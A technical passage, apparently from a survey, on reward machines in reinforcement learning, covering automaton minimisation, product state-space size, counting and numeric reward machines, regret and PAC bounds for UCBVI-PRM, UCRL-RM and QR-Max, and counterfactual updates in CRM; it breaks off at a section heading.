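Two automaton states are equivalent if every continuation produces the same rewards from both. Suppose a designer draws one state for having coffee from the left-hand machine and another for having coffee from the right-hand one. If the agent has to go to the same office either way, the two states are equivalent and can be merged without changing the task.

Hopcroft's algorithm finds all such merges. For an automaton that only accepts or rejects, it starts with two groups, the final states and all others. It splits a group whenever the same label takes two of its members to different groups, until no group needs splitting. Each remaining group becomes one state. For a reward machine with rewards on its arrows, the starting groups should instead contain states whose rewards match on every label.

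The program must build an automaton before minimising it, and that first automaton may already be too large. MONA, the tool that Zhu and colleagues use, avoids much of this problem by building small automata for parts of the formula and minimising after each combination. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) recommends the same practice for specifications over infinite sequences, where minimising the intermediate automata can greatly speed up the search for a strategy. Zhu and colleagues also tried Brzozowski's algorithm, which reverses the automaton, makes it deterministic and removes unreachable states, then repeats these steps. Hopcroft's approach was clearly better on most of their benchmarks.

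If each rewarded formula has its own automaton, the automata's sizes multiply when they are combined. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is minimal, the combination is minimal too, so a designer can add a formula without minimising everything again. The proof assumes that the combined automaton must show which formulas are satisfied. If only the total reward matters, more merging may be possible. For example, suppose one formula gives a reward of 1 when the latest label contains coffee, and another gives 1 when it contains mail. The designer can merge the combined states "only coffee" and "only mail" because they give the same total reward now and after any later labels.

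Minimising a machine removes only redundancy, so it keeps all the information that the task needs. The machine for ten unordered items is already minimal, because any two different sets of collected items leave different items to find. A program can store the machine's state as ten bits, one per item, and a neural network can take those bits as input instead of a one-hot vector with 1,023 entries. A table of Q-values still needs a row for every combination of bits that occurs.

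### Keeping only reachable pairs

Some pairs never occur, so the program doesn't need to store them. A learner can create a table entry when it first visits a pair. A planner can build the product outwards from the start pair. Brafman and colleagues suggest first removing unreachable states from each automaton and minimising it.

How much this saves depends on the environment. On the open grid, the agent can't stand on an item's cell without having collected that item, so each of the ten item cells rules out the 512 subsets that lack its item. This removes only 5,120 of the 102,300 pairs, or 5%, and leaves 97,180.

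The reduction can be much larger in a corridor. If the agent starts in the middle, with five items on each side, it always collects the items on each side in the same order. Its progress depends only on how far it has been to the left and to the right, so it can reach only 6 × 6 = 36 subsets. Of these, 35 are non-terminal, instead of 1,023. If the agent starts at one end, it can reach only ten non-terminal subsets. The designer doesn't have to work this out in advance, because a table that grows on demand stores only the subsets the agent reaches.

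### Removing orderings and distinctions

A designer can also shrink the machine by changing the task. Fixing the order of the ten items cuts it from 1,023 non-terminal states to ten, but may rule out the best route. Suppose an agent in a corridor must collect one item that is one cell to its left and another that is three cells to its right. Collecting the left item first takes 1 + 4 = 5 steps, while collecting the right one first takes 3 + 4 = 7. If the designer requires the right item first, the agent must take two extra steps however well it learns.

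A partial order is often a reasonable compromise. If the agent must collect five items from one room and then five from another, in any order within each room, the machine needs 31 + 31 = 62 non-terminal states, which gives 6,200 pairs on the 100-cell grid. If the rooms are far apart, the best route would probably finish one room before starting the other, but the designer still has to choose the right room to start with.

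If the items are interchangeable, the automaton may only have to count them. For ten coffees from the same coffee machine, ten non-terminal states are enough. But if the items lie in different cells and disappear when the agent takes them, the future depends on which ones are left. The environment state s must then record which of the ten items remain, which again gives 1,024 possible subsets.

Another option is to move detail into the event labels, as *Do It for HER* does (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026). In its example, a warehouse robot must reach an object, check its identity number and confirm that its weight is below a limit. A single logical formula covers all three conditions, and a general-purpose solver evaluates it at each step. The automaton receives only true or false, so its size does not depend on how precisely the robot measures position or weight. The task "pick up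 the object, then deliver it" needs two non-terminal states.

However, a label can only cover conditions on the current step. Olivieri and colleagues exclude expressions that compare a variable's current value with its next one, partly because such comparisons can make the logic undecidable. For a condition like "heavier than the previous object", either the environment state or the automaton state would have to store the previous object's weight.

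### Counters in place of states

The counting reward automata of Bester and colleagues replace long chains of states with counters. In one of their office tasks, the agent collects a random number of mail items, makes one coffee for each, and delivers everything. Their automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters, regardless of the maximum number of items. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of task stage and counter values. Bester and colleagues needed complex algorithms to generate these machines and found them hard to check.

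Counters shorten the description, but the learner still has to distinguish their values. If A occurs at most ten times in the earlier task of matching the number of Cs to the number of As, an ordinary reward machine needs 21 states: eleven for the number of As so far (0 to 10) and ten for the number of Cs still to come (1 to 10). A counting automaton needs only two states and one counter, but the same 21 combinations of state and count can occur. The expected return depends on how many Cs remain, so a Q-table needs entries for all 21. On a 100-cell grid, both methods have up to 2,100 product states.

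The formal definition makes the number of combinations even larger, because it includes every counter value up to the cap set by the episode length. With episodes of at most 100 steps, increments of 1 and two counters, there are 10,000 combinations of counter values for every cell and machine state. The agent will never reach most of them. Bester and colleagues suggest storing only the counter values that have occurred, but the basic version of their learning algorithm updates every combination after each step.

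Bester and colleagues also report large gains in sample efficiency, but part of these gains comes from how they set up the comparison. For a task with a varying count, they trained a single policy with the counting automaton, while the alternatives used a separate reward machine and policy for each count. One larger reward machine with a limit on the count could have covered all the cases. On a task without counting, where their method and the corresponding reward machine method are equivalent, the two performed similarly, as they expected.

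A counter could still help a neural network that receives the count as a number, because the network might apply what it learned with four Cs remaining when five remain. A one-hot vector does not encode that four and five are close. Bester and colleagues used a network only on a task whose counter values never change, so their experiments do not test this.

### Numeric features

Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, add numbers for a different purpose, to give the agent more frequent feedback. Their agent visits objects a, b and c in order on a 41 × 41 grid, and the machine rewards it at each step with −d, where d is the distance to the next object. The machine still changes state only when the agent reaches an object, and it has three non-terminal states, like the ordinary machine. The agent's position and current target determine the distance, so the numeric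 feature neither adds nor removes pairs.

That feedback made learning faster than with an ordinary reward machine and automatically generated intermediate rewards. It also changed which policy was best. With one target the agent found the shortest path, but with more it settled on worse behaviour until the researchers raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for two targets and 100,000 for three.

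Levina and colleagues leave the cause to future work, but a likely cause is that reaching an object brings a larger penalty for being far from the next one. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent is one step from a, and b is 20 steps beyond a. Stepping back and forth beside a forever gives a discounted return of about −15, while collecting a and walking to b gives about −101. Without a large final reward, the agent does better by never collecting a.

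Levina and colleagues also tried giving a small fixed reward r whenever the distance decreases and a larger reward R on arrival. This also needs no extra states, but r must be small enough that the agent doesn't gain by walking back and forth. For two possible targets in opposite corners, they derive the condition r < R(1 − γ).

### What a larger automaton costs

If the learner uses a table, memory grows with the number of reachable pairs. With four actions and eight bytes per entry, the table takes about 3.3 megabytes for ten unordered items and about 3.4 gigabytes for twenty. Computing time also grows for planners that repeatedly update every pair and for learning methods that update every machine state after each real step. Plain product learning updates one entry per step, so its time per step does not depend on the size of the machine.

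Tasks with more stages are harder to learn, because the reward arrives later and random exploration reaches it less often. A machine can have more states without having more stages. Collecting ten items takes ten stages in any order or in a fixed order, although the any-order machine has about a hundred times as many states. The any-order task is also easier to complete by chance. If a wandering agent is equally likely to come across any of the ten items at each encounter, it needs about 29 encounters on average to collect them in any order, but 100 to collect them in a fixed order, because nine out of ten encounters are then with the wrong item.

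If the designer supplies the machine and the labelling function, the number of unknown quantities need not grow with the machine. On a 100-cell grid with four actions, the learner has to find out where each of the 400 cell-action pairs leads. That number is the same for a machine with ten states or 1,023, provided that the environment's dynamics do not depend on the machine state. The learner can compute everything else from the machine. Plain product learning does not use this fact, so it estimates 4,000 separate Q-values for the ordered task and 409,200 for the unordered one. Bounds on regret, the reward a learner loses during training compared with an optimal policy, quantify how much of that extra estimation a learner can avoid.

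## What the added states cost in samples: the theory

Regret is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with following an optimal policy from the start. An agent that learns slowly therefore has high regret even if its final policy is optimal. Researchers define regret in two ways, depending on whether the agent restarts after a fixed number of steps or runs without interruption.

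### Regret, horizon and diameter

In the episodic version, every episode lasts H steps, where H is the horizon, and K episodes take T = HK steps in total. Lin and Zhang define regret as a sum over episodes:

Regret = Σₖ [ V\*(start) − Vₖ(start) ]

V\* is the largest expected total reward in one episode, and Vₖ is the expected total reward of the learner's policy in episode k, both without discounting. In the corridor with H = 6, the agent has just enough time to deliver the coffee, so V\* = 1. An episode in which the learner's policy has a 0.2 probability of success adds 0.8 to the regret.

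Bourel and colleagues study an agent that never restarts. They write g\* for the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can earn, and define regret after T steps as T·g\* minus the reward the agent has collected. Suppose the corridor task repeats forever, with a reward of 1 per delivery. A round trip between the coffee and the office takes eight steps, so g\* = 1/8. About 1,250 deliveries are possible in 10,000 steps, so an agent that has made 900 has a regret of about 350.

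Rewards in both settings lie between 0 and 1 per step, so regret over T steps cannot exceed T, and a bound is useful only if it grows more slowly than T. Most of the bounds below grow as √T, so the bound on average regret per step halves when the number of steps quadruples.

An agent that never restarts has to recover from its own mistakes, so its regret depends on how long it takes to get from one state to another. The diameter D of an MDP is the largest expected number of steps this takes over all ordered pairs of states, using the fastest policy for each pair. The corridor alone has diameter 4, the distance between its two ends.

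The product has its own diameter, D×, which can be larger. In the repeated delivery task, to get from cell 0 with coffee to cell 1 without coffee, the agent must walk to the office (four steps) and back to cell 1 (three steps). If we leave out the pairs that can never occur, this is the longest such trip, so D× = 7.

### What a structure-blind learner pays

Let O be the number of environment states, Q the number of machine states and A the number of actions. A learner that treats each pair of environment and machine states as an unrelated state faces an MDP with QO states. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(HQOAT) for episodic MDPs of that size, and Lin and Zhang treat this as the regret that comes from ignoring the machine's structure.

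A rough calculation explains the square root. If the learner spreads T steps evenly over QOA combinations of pair and action, it tries each one about T/(QOA) times. An average over n samples is typically off by about 1/√n, so the learner's errors and its loss per step are proportional to √(QOA/T). Over T steps, this loss adds up to √(QOAT). The factor √H reflects how much a single wrong move can affect the rest of the episode.

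Bourel and colleagues point out that the standard lower bounds come from MDPs constructed to be worst cases, and that those for the average-reward setting don't have the form of a product. The same objection applies to Lin and Zhang's figure. That figure limits the guarantee possible for a structure-blind learner over all MDPs with QO states, but it does not prove that such a learner must lose this much on a product.

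A learner that knows the machine only has to estimate p(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on the machine state u. Suppose the corridor is slippery, and the agent has moved left from cell 2 thirty times without coffee and twenty times with it. A learner that ignores this structure estimates the chance of slipping separately for each machine state, from 30 and 20 samples, while a learner that pools the data makes one estimate from all 50 and uses it in both states. CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) uses the same fact without estimating p, by replaying each step in every machine state.

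### UCBVI-PRM

Lin and Zhang's algorithm, UCBVI-PRM, adapts an established method for episodic MDPs called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). The learner knows the machine, including any transition probabilities τ, but not p. In each episode it does the following:

1. Count how often each action a in each environment state s has led to each s′, regardless of the machine state. Dividing by the number of times the agent took a in s gives an estimate p̂(s′ | s, a).
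2. Multiply p̂ by τ to get estimated transition probabilities for the product.
3. Work backwards from step H to step 1. The value of an action in a pair is its estimated immediate reward, plus the expected value of the next pair, plus a bonus for uncertainty. The value may not exceed H or the value from the previous episode. If the agent has never tried a in s, the value is H for every machine state.
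4. Run the episode, always taking the action with the highest value, and add the new transitions to the data.

The bonus makes the estimated values optimistic, meaning that with high probability they are at least as large as the true optimal values. An action can therefore look best either because it is good or because the agent has too little data about it. In the second case, trying the action supplies the missing data.

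The bonus is also where Lin and Zhang use the machine's structure most directly. They define the expected value of arriving in s′, averaged over the machine's possible moves:

W(u, s, a, s′) = Σ τ(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′)) · V(s′, u′)

The sum runs over the next machine states u′. Since the learner knows τ, its only uncertainty about the average of W comes from p̂. The first term of the bonus is √(8ι · Var / N(s, a)), where Var is the variance of W when s′ follows p̂, and ι is a logarithmic factor. N(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken a in s, across all machine states, so experience in one machine state shrinks the bonus in all the others.

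Using the variance also saves a factor of √H. The variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole episode's reward, which is at most H², so the average variance per step is at most H and the typical deviation is at most √H. A cruder bonus would assume that every step could change the return by as much as H.

Lin and Zhang prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ:

Regret ≤ 72ι√(HOAT) + 2500ι²H²O²A^(3/2) + 4H√(Tι), where ι = ln(6QOAT/ρ)

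Without constants and logarithms, this is √(HOAT) + H²O²A^(3/2) + H√T. The number of machine states, Q, appears only inside the logarithm ι, so doubling Q adds 0.69 to ι. The first term is the best possible up to logarithms, because a machine with one state gives an ordinary MDP with O states, for which no learner can guarantee less than order √(HOAT).

### When the gain applies

For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, a horizon of 20 and a machine with 16 states, removing Q from √(HQOAT) divides it by √16 = 4. The average regret per step is proportional to √(HQOA/T) for the structure-blind learner and √(HOA/T) for the learner that uses the structure, so the latter reaches the same average regret in one-sixteenth as many steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an average regret of 0.01 takes 1.28 billion steps with the first formula and 80 million with the second.

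However, these figures use only the first term of the bound. The second term, H²O²A^(3/2), grows with T only through a logarithm, and it is smaller than the first only if T is at least H³O³A². Here that is 20³ × 100³ × 4² = 1.28 × 10¹¹ steps, or 6.4 billion episodes, far more than the 80 million steps in the example. At that T, the first term corresponds to an average regret of only 0.00025 per step. The bound's simple form also requires OA to be at least H, because of the third term, and this holds easily here.

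The bound is even weaker when its constants are included. For ρ = 0.05, it stays above T, the most any learner can lose, until about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ steps. The theorem establishes how regret grows in the long run, but it cannot be used to estimate how many steps a designer will need on a problem of this size.

In experiments, the algorithm can work well long before that. Lin and Zhang first used RiverSwim, a row of states in which swimming right succeeds only some of the time and swimming left always succeeds. The agent earned a reward for visiting both ends in sequence. They compared UCBVI-PRM with the two variants of UCRL-RM, an algorithm by Bourel and colleagues, on rows of 5, 10 and 15 states with horizons of 10, 20 and 30. UCBVI-PRM's advantage was unclear on the shortest row and grew with the length of the row and the horizon. Part of this advantage may come from the setting, because UCRL-RM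 is designed for agents that never restart.

The second test used the warehouse robot with random delays, on grids of 3 × 3, 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 cells. Here the baseline was UCBVI on the product. UCBVI-PRM had lower regret on all three grids, and the margin grew with grid size. Lin and Zhang averaged 16 runs and tuned each algorithm over the same number of settings. They varied the environment and the horizon but not the machine, so these experiments do not test how regret depends on Q.

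UCBVI-PRM reduces the number of samples needed but does not save computing time. For the machine with ten unordered items and 1,023 states, step 3 of the procedure computes about 8.2 million action values (20 steps × 102,300 pairs × 4 actions). In their experiments, Lin and Zhang sped up the algorithm with a standard trick that does not change the order of the bound.

### Exploring before the reward is known

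Because p does not depend on the task, an agent can also learn it before anyone has written a reward machine. In Lin and Zhang's method, the agent takes each environment state in turn and learns policies that visit it as often as possible. It then collects runs by choosing at random among all these policies, estimates p from those runs, and plans for whatever reward the designer supplies later.

The method relies on a bound for how much an error in p̂ can change a policy's expected return. Let G be the largest expected reward of any single run. The change is at most G times the sum, over all steps and all triples (s, a, s′), of the error |p̂(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)| weighted by the probability that the agent takes a in s at that step. The bound holds for any reward that depends on history, with or without a finite machine. The agent need not explore states it can hardly ever reach, because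 errors there have almost no weight.

The number of exploration episodes grows as O⁵A³H²G²/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss in expected return. If the later reward comes from a reward machine, the planner can solve the product exactly and adds no further error. The formula does not depend on Q, so one round of exploration would be enough for machines of any size. But for the 100-cell grid with H = 20, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ episodes even without its constant factor. Lin and Zhang cite a bound for Markovian rewards that grows with O² instead of O⁵.

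### UCRL-RM and UCRL-PRM

Bourel and colleagues published UCRL-RM in 2023 for deterministic reward machines and extended it to UCRL-PRM in 2024 for probabilistic ones. Both algorithms build on UCRL2, a standard algorithm for average-reward problems. They require that the agent can get from any pair of environment state and machine state to any other, which rules out terminal states.

UCRL-RM also counts transitions for each (s, a) across all machine states, but its optimism comes from a set of transition functions rather than a bonus. The set contains every transition function that is plausible given the data. UCRL-RM picks the one that allows the highest average reward and follows the best policy for it. It computes a new policy when the number of visits to some (s, a) has doubled.

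UCRL-PRM estimates the machine's transition probabilities from a second set of counts, which record how often label σ in machine state u led to each u′. Searching exactly over all combinations of plausible environments and machines would be NP-hard in general, so the algorithm searches a somewhat larger set of products that contains all these combinations and is easier to search.

Both algorithms have an L1 variant, which bounds the total error of each estimated distribution, and a B variant, which uses Bernstein's inequality to bound the error of each probability separately. The table leaves out logarithms and lower-order terms. In it, K is the largest number of environment states that can follow any one state and action, K′ is the corresponding number for machine states, and K″ is the number for pairs. E is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state.

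| Variant | Structure-blind learner | UCRL-RM, at worst | UCRL-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | D×·QO·√(AT) | D×·O·√(AT) | D×·√((O²A + Q²E)T) |
| B | D×·√(QOAK″T) | D×·√(OAKT) | D×·√((OAK + QEK′)T) |

On a grid, K is small because a move can end in only a few cells, so the B variant usually has the better bound. Lin and Zhang appear to swap the two variants when they compare their result with them.

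Learning the machine's probabilities adds little to the bound if the machine is much smaller than the environment. With O = 100, A = 4, Q = 16 and E = 3, O²A is 40,000 and Q²E is 768, so the L1 bound for UCRL-PRM is about 1% above the worst case for UCRL-RM. The structure-blind bound is about 16 times as large. The main gain comes from replacing a product of Q and O with a sum.

### The RM-restricted diameter

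For deterministic machines, Bourel and colleagues prove a sharper result in which smaller, local diameters replace most occurrences of D×. An error in p̂(s′ | s, a) matters only to the extent that the possible next pairs differ in value. An agent in the worse of two pairs can travel to the better one, and rewards are at most 1 per step, so the difference in value is no more than the travel time between them.

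From a pair (s, u), the machine can usually move to only a few states in one step. The RM-restricted diameter of (s, u) is the largest expected number of steps, under the fastest policy, between any two pairs whose machine states are among those few, so it is never larger than D×. In the regret bound for UCRL-RM, each environment state contributes the square of its largest restricted diameter instead of (D×)², although a smaller term still depends on D×.

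Their example has a machine with Q states in a circle and an environment with two states. Nothing happens in the first environment state. In the second, one action moves the machine a step clockwise and the other moves it a step anticlockwise. The agent needs 1/δ steps on average to get from the first environment state to the second, where δ is below one half. Reaching the opposite side of the circle takes Q/2 machine moves, so D× is about Q/(2δ). But a single move leads only to neighbouring machine states, so the restricted diameters are about 1/δ in the first environment state and 2/δ in the second.

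The restricted diameters are therefore between about 2/Q and 4/Q of the full diameter D×. With Q = 16 and δ = 0.1, they are 10 and 21, while D× is 81. In such cases the main term of the regret bound falls by a further factor proportional to Q. The gain depends on the task, though, because if the machine can jump from some state to any other, the restricted diameter for that state equals D×.

### How the machine's size returns

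D× is a property of the product, so a larger machine can still increase regret by increasing D×. Bourel and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. They construct a family of problems in which every algorithm has expected regret of at least a constant times √(D×·OAT), even when given the machine and its rewards.

In these problems, the environment is a branching tree of states. The agent walks to a leaf and chooses an action there, which gives it roughly OA options. Each option leads to one of two states, A or B, with equal probability, except for one secret option that leads to A slightly more often. The machine has two loops of about Q/2 states each. Arriving in A starts the machine on a loop where the agent keeps earning rewards, and arriving in B starts it on a loop without any. The agent's choice of leaf matters only when the machine is back in its start state. (Unlike the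 rest of the paper, the construction uses labels that depend on the next state.)

Each useful decision therefore requires a trip around a loop, which takes on the order of D× steps. In T steps the agent can make about T/D× such decisions, each affecting about D× reward. The agent loses about D×·√(OA·T/D×) = √(D×·OAT) reward while finding the best of OA options.

Q does not appear in this formula, but the theorem requires D× to be at least Q(6 + 2 log_A O), where log_A is the logarithm to base A. With Q = 16, O = 100 and A = 4, this minimum is about 202. Within this family, the lower bound therefore grows at least as fast as √Q. Sharing data between machine states cannot prevent this, because the regret comes from how rarely the agent can test a choice.

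The horizon H plays a similar role in the episodic bound. Each episode must be long enough to finish the task, so a task with more stages in a fixed order needs a larger H.

In both cases, the distance between the machine's states matters as well as their number. Suppose the agent collects ten items in any order and then starts again. The machine has 1,023 states, but the agent can get from any state to any other by collecting at most 18 items. It needs all 18 when it has only one item and must reach the state where it has every item except that one, because it has to collect nine items to finish the round and nine more in the next. If the order is fixed, the machine has ten states and the agent needs at most nine items. The machine for the unordered task therefore has about a hundred times as many states, but its diameter, the largest distance between any two states, is only twice as large.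 In a machine that runs through 1,023 states in a fixed cycle, getting from one state to another could take up to 1,022 events.

### Counting visits with QR-Max

Another kind of guarantee limits the number of bad steps instead of the total loss. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct) if, with high probability, the number of steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than optimal is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) prove such a guarantee for discounted rewards in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*. Their algorithm, QR-Max, extends the established R-Max algorithm.

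R-Max gives every action the highest conceivable value until the agent has tried it m times, and then uses the estimated probabilities and rewards instead. On the product, it needs m tries for each combination of pair and action, or QOA·m in total. QR-Max keeps two separate sets of counters. The first covers each environment state and action and has a threshold of m_E visits. The second covers each machine state u and next environment state s′ and has a threshold of m_Q. When the first counter for (s, a) reaches its threshold, the algorithm uses the estimate of p(s′ | s, a) in every machine state. The total number of visits it needs is:

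U = OA·m_E + OQ·m_Q

The learner must observe the machine's current state and its reward, but does not need to know the machine's transition function. If the machine is deterministic, one observation of each (u, s′) is enough, so m_Q = 1. With O = 100, A = 4, Q = 16 and m = m_E = 39, QR-Max needs at most 17,200 visits and R-Max at most 249,600. With the 1,023-state machine, the bounds are 117,900 and about 16 million. Most of the 117,900 visits go into learning the machine, so a learner that already has the machine can skip them.

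With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps is at most on the order of (h·U/p₀)·log(U/δ). The effective horizon h is the number of steps after which discounting makes further rewards negligible. The probability p₀ is a lower bound on the chance that a bad policy encounters something unknown within h steps. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards of at most 1, h is 53 and p₀ is 0.005.

The thresholds in the proof are very large. With the same values and δ = 0.05 on the 100-cell grid, the formula for estimating rewards alone gives more than 12 million visits to each state-action pair. Trapasso and colleagues chose m_E = 39 empirically, so the guarantee does not cover their experiments.

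### What QR-Max saved in practice

Trapasso and colleagues compared the algorithms on three office maps of 12 × 9, 12 × 12 and 15 × 15 cells, with slippery movement and five tasks. They counted the training steps each algorithm needed before its learned policy was statistically indistinguishable from an optimal one, and averaged the counts over 30 runs. The table shows R-Max's step count divided by QR-Max's. The numbers of non-terminal machine states follow from the task descriptions.

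| Task | Machine states | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Mail to the office | 2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Coffee and mail in either order, then the office | 4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Visit A, B, C and D, then coffee and mail, then the office | 8 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.9 |

The savings factor is close to the number of machine states, as the visit-count formulas predict when learning the machine takes few samples. On the first map, going from the simplest task to the hardest raised the number of steps R-Max needed from 59,691 to 287,066, but raised the number for QR-Max only from 30,376 to 38,312. This is much more direct evidence of how added states affect the number of samples needed than Lin and Zhang's experiments, because the task changes while the map stays the same.

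Training stops when a statistical test fails to find a difference between the learned policy and the optimal one. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because the test can miss real differences when returns are noisy. On the hardest task on the largest map, even the optimal policy succeeded in only 6.55% of runs.

The results for QR-MaxRM, a variant that is also given the machine and replays each step in every machine state, need more caution. On the first map it took 10,964 steps for the simplest task and only 4,107 for the hardest. This may be because each replayed copy also increases the counter for (s, a), so that one real step counts up to eight times towards the threshold of 39. The agent would then stop exploring after fewer real visits. The published description is compatible with this explanation, but Trapasso and colleagues do not discuss it. If it is correct, part of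 the improvement comes from a lower effective threshold, which a designer could also set directly.

In a separate set of ten runs on the hardest task on the first map, QR-Max needed 24,222 steps and the best of three UCBVI variants on the product needed 250,800. Another test had a nearby coffee machine worth a reward of 1 and a better one worth 1,000. QR-Max found the better one in about 20,000 steps. QRM, a model-free method that reuses each step in every machine state, took almost 10 million because it kept using the nearer machine, and reusing data did not make up for this poor exploration. Trapasso and colleagues did not test UCBVI-PRM or UCRL-RM, saying that these optimise different criteria.

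### Where the guarantees stop

All the bounds so far assume finitely many environment states and become useless when O is very large. Trapasso and colleagues extend QR-Max to continuous states by sorting them into buckets with a hash function that tends to group similar states. In their tests, it reached near-optimal performance in about 50 episodes, while a neural network trained with deep Q-learning needed more than 500. The guarantee for this version holds only if the environment changes smoothly and each bucket contains only nearby states, and the hash function cannot ensure the latter.

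The agent must also observe the machine's state. If it doesn't, the problem is partially observable, and Bourel and colleagues leave that case to future work. Sharing counts also relies on the earlier assumption that the environment's dynamics do not depend on the machine's state. If they did, the counts would combine samples from different distributions, and more data would not correct the error.

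No comparable guarantee is possible for temporal logic over infinite sequences in general. One example is the task "reach the goal eventually", with no deadline and no discounting. In the start state, one action leads to the goal with probability x and the other leads to a trap with probability x. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent is certain to reach the goal if it always takes the first action, and never reaches it if it always takes the second.

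No fixed number of steps N is enough to learn a good policy for every x, because x can be much smaller than 1/N. The agent will then almost certainly still be in the start state after N steps and will have no evidence about which action is which. It can do no better than guess, or mix the two actions and reach the goal half the time.

A finite horizon or a discount factor removes the difficulty by changing what counts as a good policy. If x is tiny, the agent is unlikely to reach the goal within H steps with either action, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the policy's value. The bounds for UCBVI-PRM and QR-Max rely on this. The bound for UCRL-RM instead assumes that the agent can get from any pair to any other, which excludes traps, and it grows with the time this takes.

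## Reusing each step for every automaton state

UCBVI-PRM and QR-Max share data between machine states by estimating the environment's transition probabilities. CRM, which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2020, shares data without modeling the environment. After each real step, it computes what would have happened if the machine had been in each of its other states, then passes all of these versions of the step to an ordinary learning algorithm.

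### The algorithm

CRM changes only the learning step of plain product learning. Suppose the agent takes action a in the pair (s, u) and arrives in s′. The program then does the following:

1. Compute the label σ = L(s, a, s′). Once is enough, because the label does not depend on the machine state.
2. For every non-terminal machine state ū, look up the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū, σ) and the next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, σ).
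3. For every ū, update the entry q(s, ū, a) towards the target r̄ + γ · max q(s′, ū′, a′). If s′ or ū′ is terminal, the target is r̄ alone.
4. Move the real machine from u to δᵤ(u, σ) and choose the next action from there.

A machine with |U| non-terminal states therefore gives |U| updates per step. The update with ū = u is the one that plain product learning would make. The others are counterfactual, and the program discards their next machine states after the update, so they affect the agent only by changing values in the table. Adding these updates to tabular Q-learning takes two extra lines of code.

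If the agent is learning several tasks in the same environment, the program can replay each step in every state of every task's machine. A step the agent took while fetching mail then also improves its policy for fetching coffee.

### Ten moves in the corridor

Suppose the agent in the corridor starts in cell 2 and walks to the office without coffee. It then fetches the coffee and delivers it, visiting cells 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in total. All values start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old value with the target. The table shows the two values that CRM writes after each move, both for the action the agent took in the cell it left.

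| Move | Label | Real machine state before the move | New value for u₀ | New value for u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 | none | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 → 4 | {office} | u₀ | 0 | 1 |
| 4 → 3 | none | u₀ | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 → 2 | none | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 1 | none | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 0 | {coffee} | u₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 → 1 | none | u₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 → 2 | none | u₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | none | u₁ | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 → 4 | {office} | u₁ | 0 | 1 |

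Plain product learning makes ten updates, one per move, and only the last has a non-zero target. After the ten updates, the only non-zero value is q(3, u₁, right) = 1. That value is still 0 on the ninth move, so the agent learns nothing about moving right from cell 2 with coffee.

CRM makes 20 updates. On the second move, before the agent has fetched any coffee, CRM learns q(3, u₁, right) = 1. The real machine is in u₀ at that point and gives no reward, but in u₁ the same move would have earned 1 and ended the episode. That value is already in the table by the ninth move, so the agent also learns q(2, u₁, right) = 0.9.

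The third non-zero value, q(4, u₁, left) = 0.9, is useless because the agent is never in the office with coffee while the task continues.

Each CRM update still uses values from only one step ahead, so CRM spreads values through the table no faster than Q-learning. If the agent repeats these ten moves in every episode, plain product learning gives the start pair its correct value of 0.590 in the sixth episode, and CRM does so in the fifth. A planner that knew the machine could compute the value after the first episode, because the agent has tried every move on the best route by then. Replaying the stored steps in reverse order would also be enough, with or without CRM.

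The saving is larger if the agent spends more time near the office first. Suppose it moves back and forth between cells 1 and 4 without reaching the coffee. By the end of its third trip to the right, CRM has the correct values for moving right with coffee from cells 1, 2 and 3, while all the values in plain product learning are still zero.

### Why the copies are valid samples

Q-learning estimates the value of action a in the pair (s, ū) from next pairs drawn from the product's transition probabilities. The environment's transition probability, p(s′ | s, a), does not depend on the machine state, so an s′ observed while the machine was in u is an equally valid sample for ū. The program computes the reward and next machine state for ū exactly from the machine's definition.

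To reuse a step for every machine state, the learner must be given the machine, because it has to look up transitions from states the machine is not currently in. QR-MaxRM can do this because it receives the machine, unlike QR-Max.

Copying a step also requires that the environment behaves the same way in every automaton state. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi et al., 2026) studies a case where it does not. An agent treats a patient on a 5 × 5 grid. At each step without medicine, the patient's symptom level rises by 1 with probability 0.75. Once the agent has visited gene sites G₁, G₂, G₁ and G₄ in that order, the level instead falls by 1 with probability 0.75. The automaton tracks progress through this sequence, so its state determines how the environment behaves.

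A step on which the symptoms rose cannot occur after the switch. If the program copied it to the automaton state for a treated patient, the agent would learn that treatment doesn't work. Corazza and colleagues therefore let a step update only automaton states with the same transition probabilities as the current state. Tracking this sequence takes five states, four before the switch and one after it. A step from before the switch can update all four earlier states, and a step from after it can update only the last state.

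Partial observation causes a similar problem even if the underlying environment is Markovian. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) points out that an observed step may be possible in one machine state and impossible in another, so copying it biases the Q-values. Suppose a drawer opens only if the agent has a key. The agent cannot observe whether it has the key, but the machine state records whether it has picked one up. Pulling the drawer without the key leaves it closed. Copying that step to the "has key" state would teach the agent that pulling fails there too. The machine state here carries information about the hidden part of the environment, and CRM ignores this information when it copies steps.

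### Convergence

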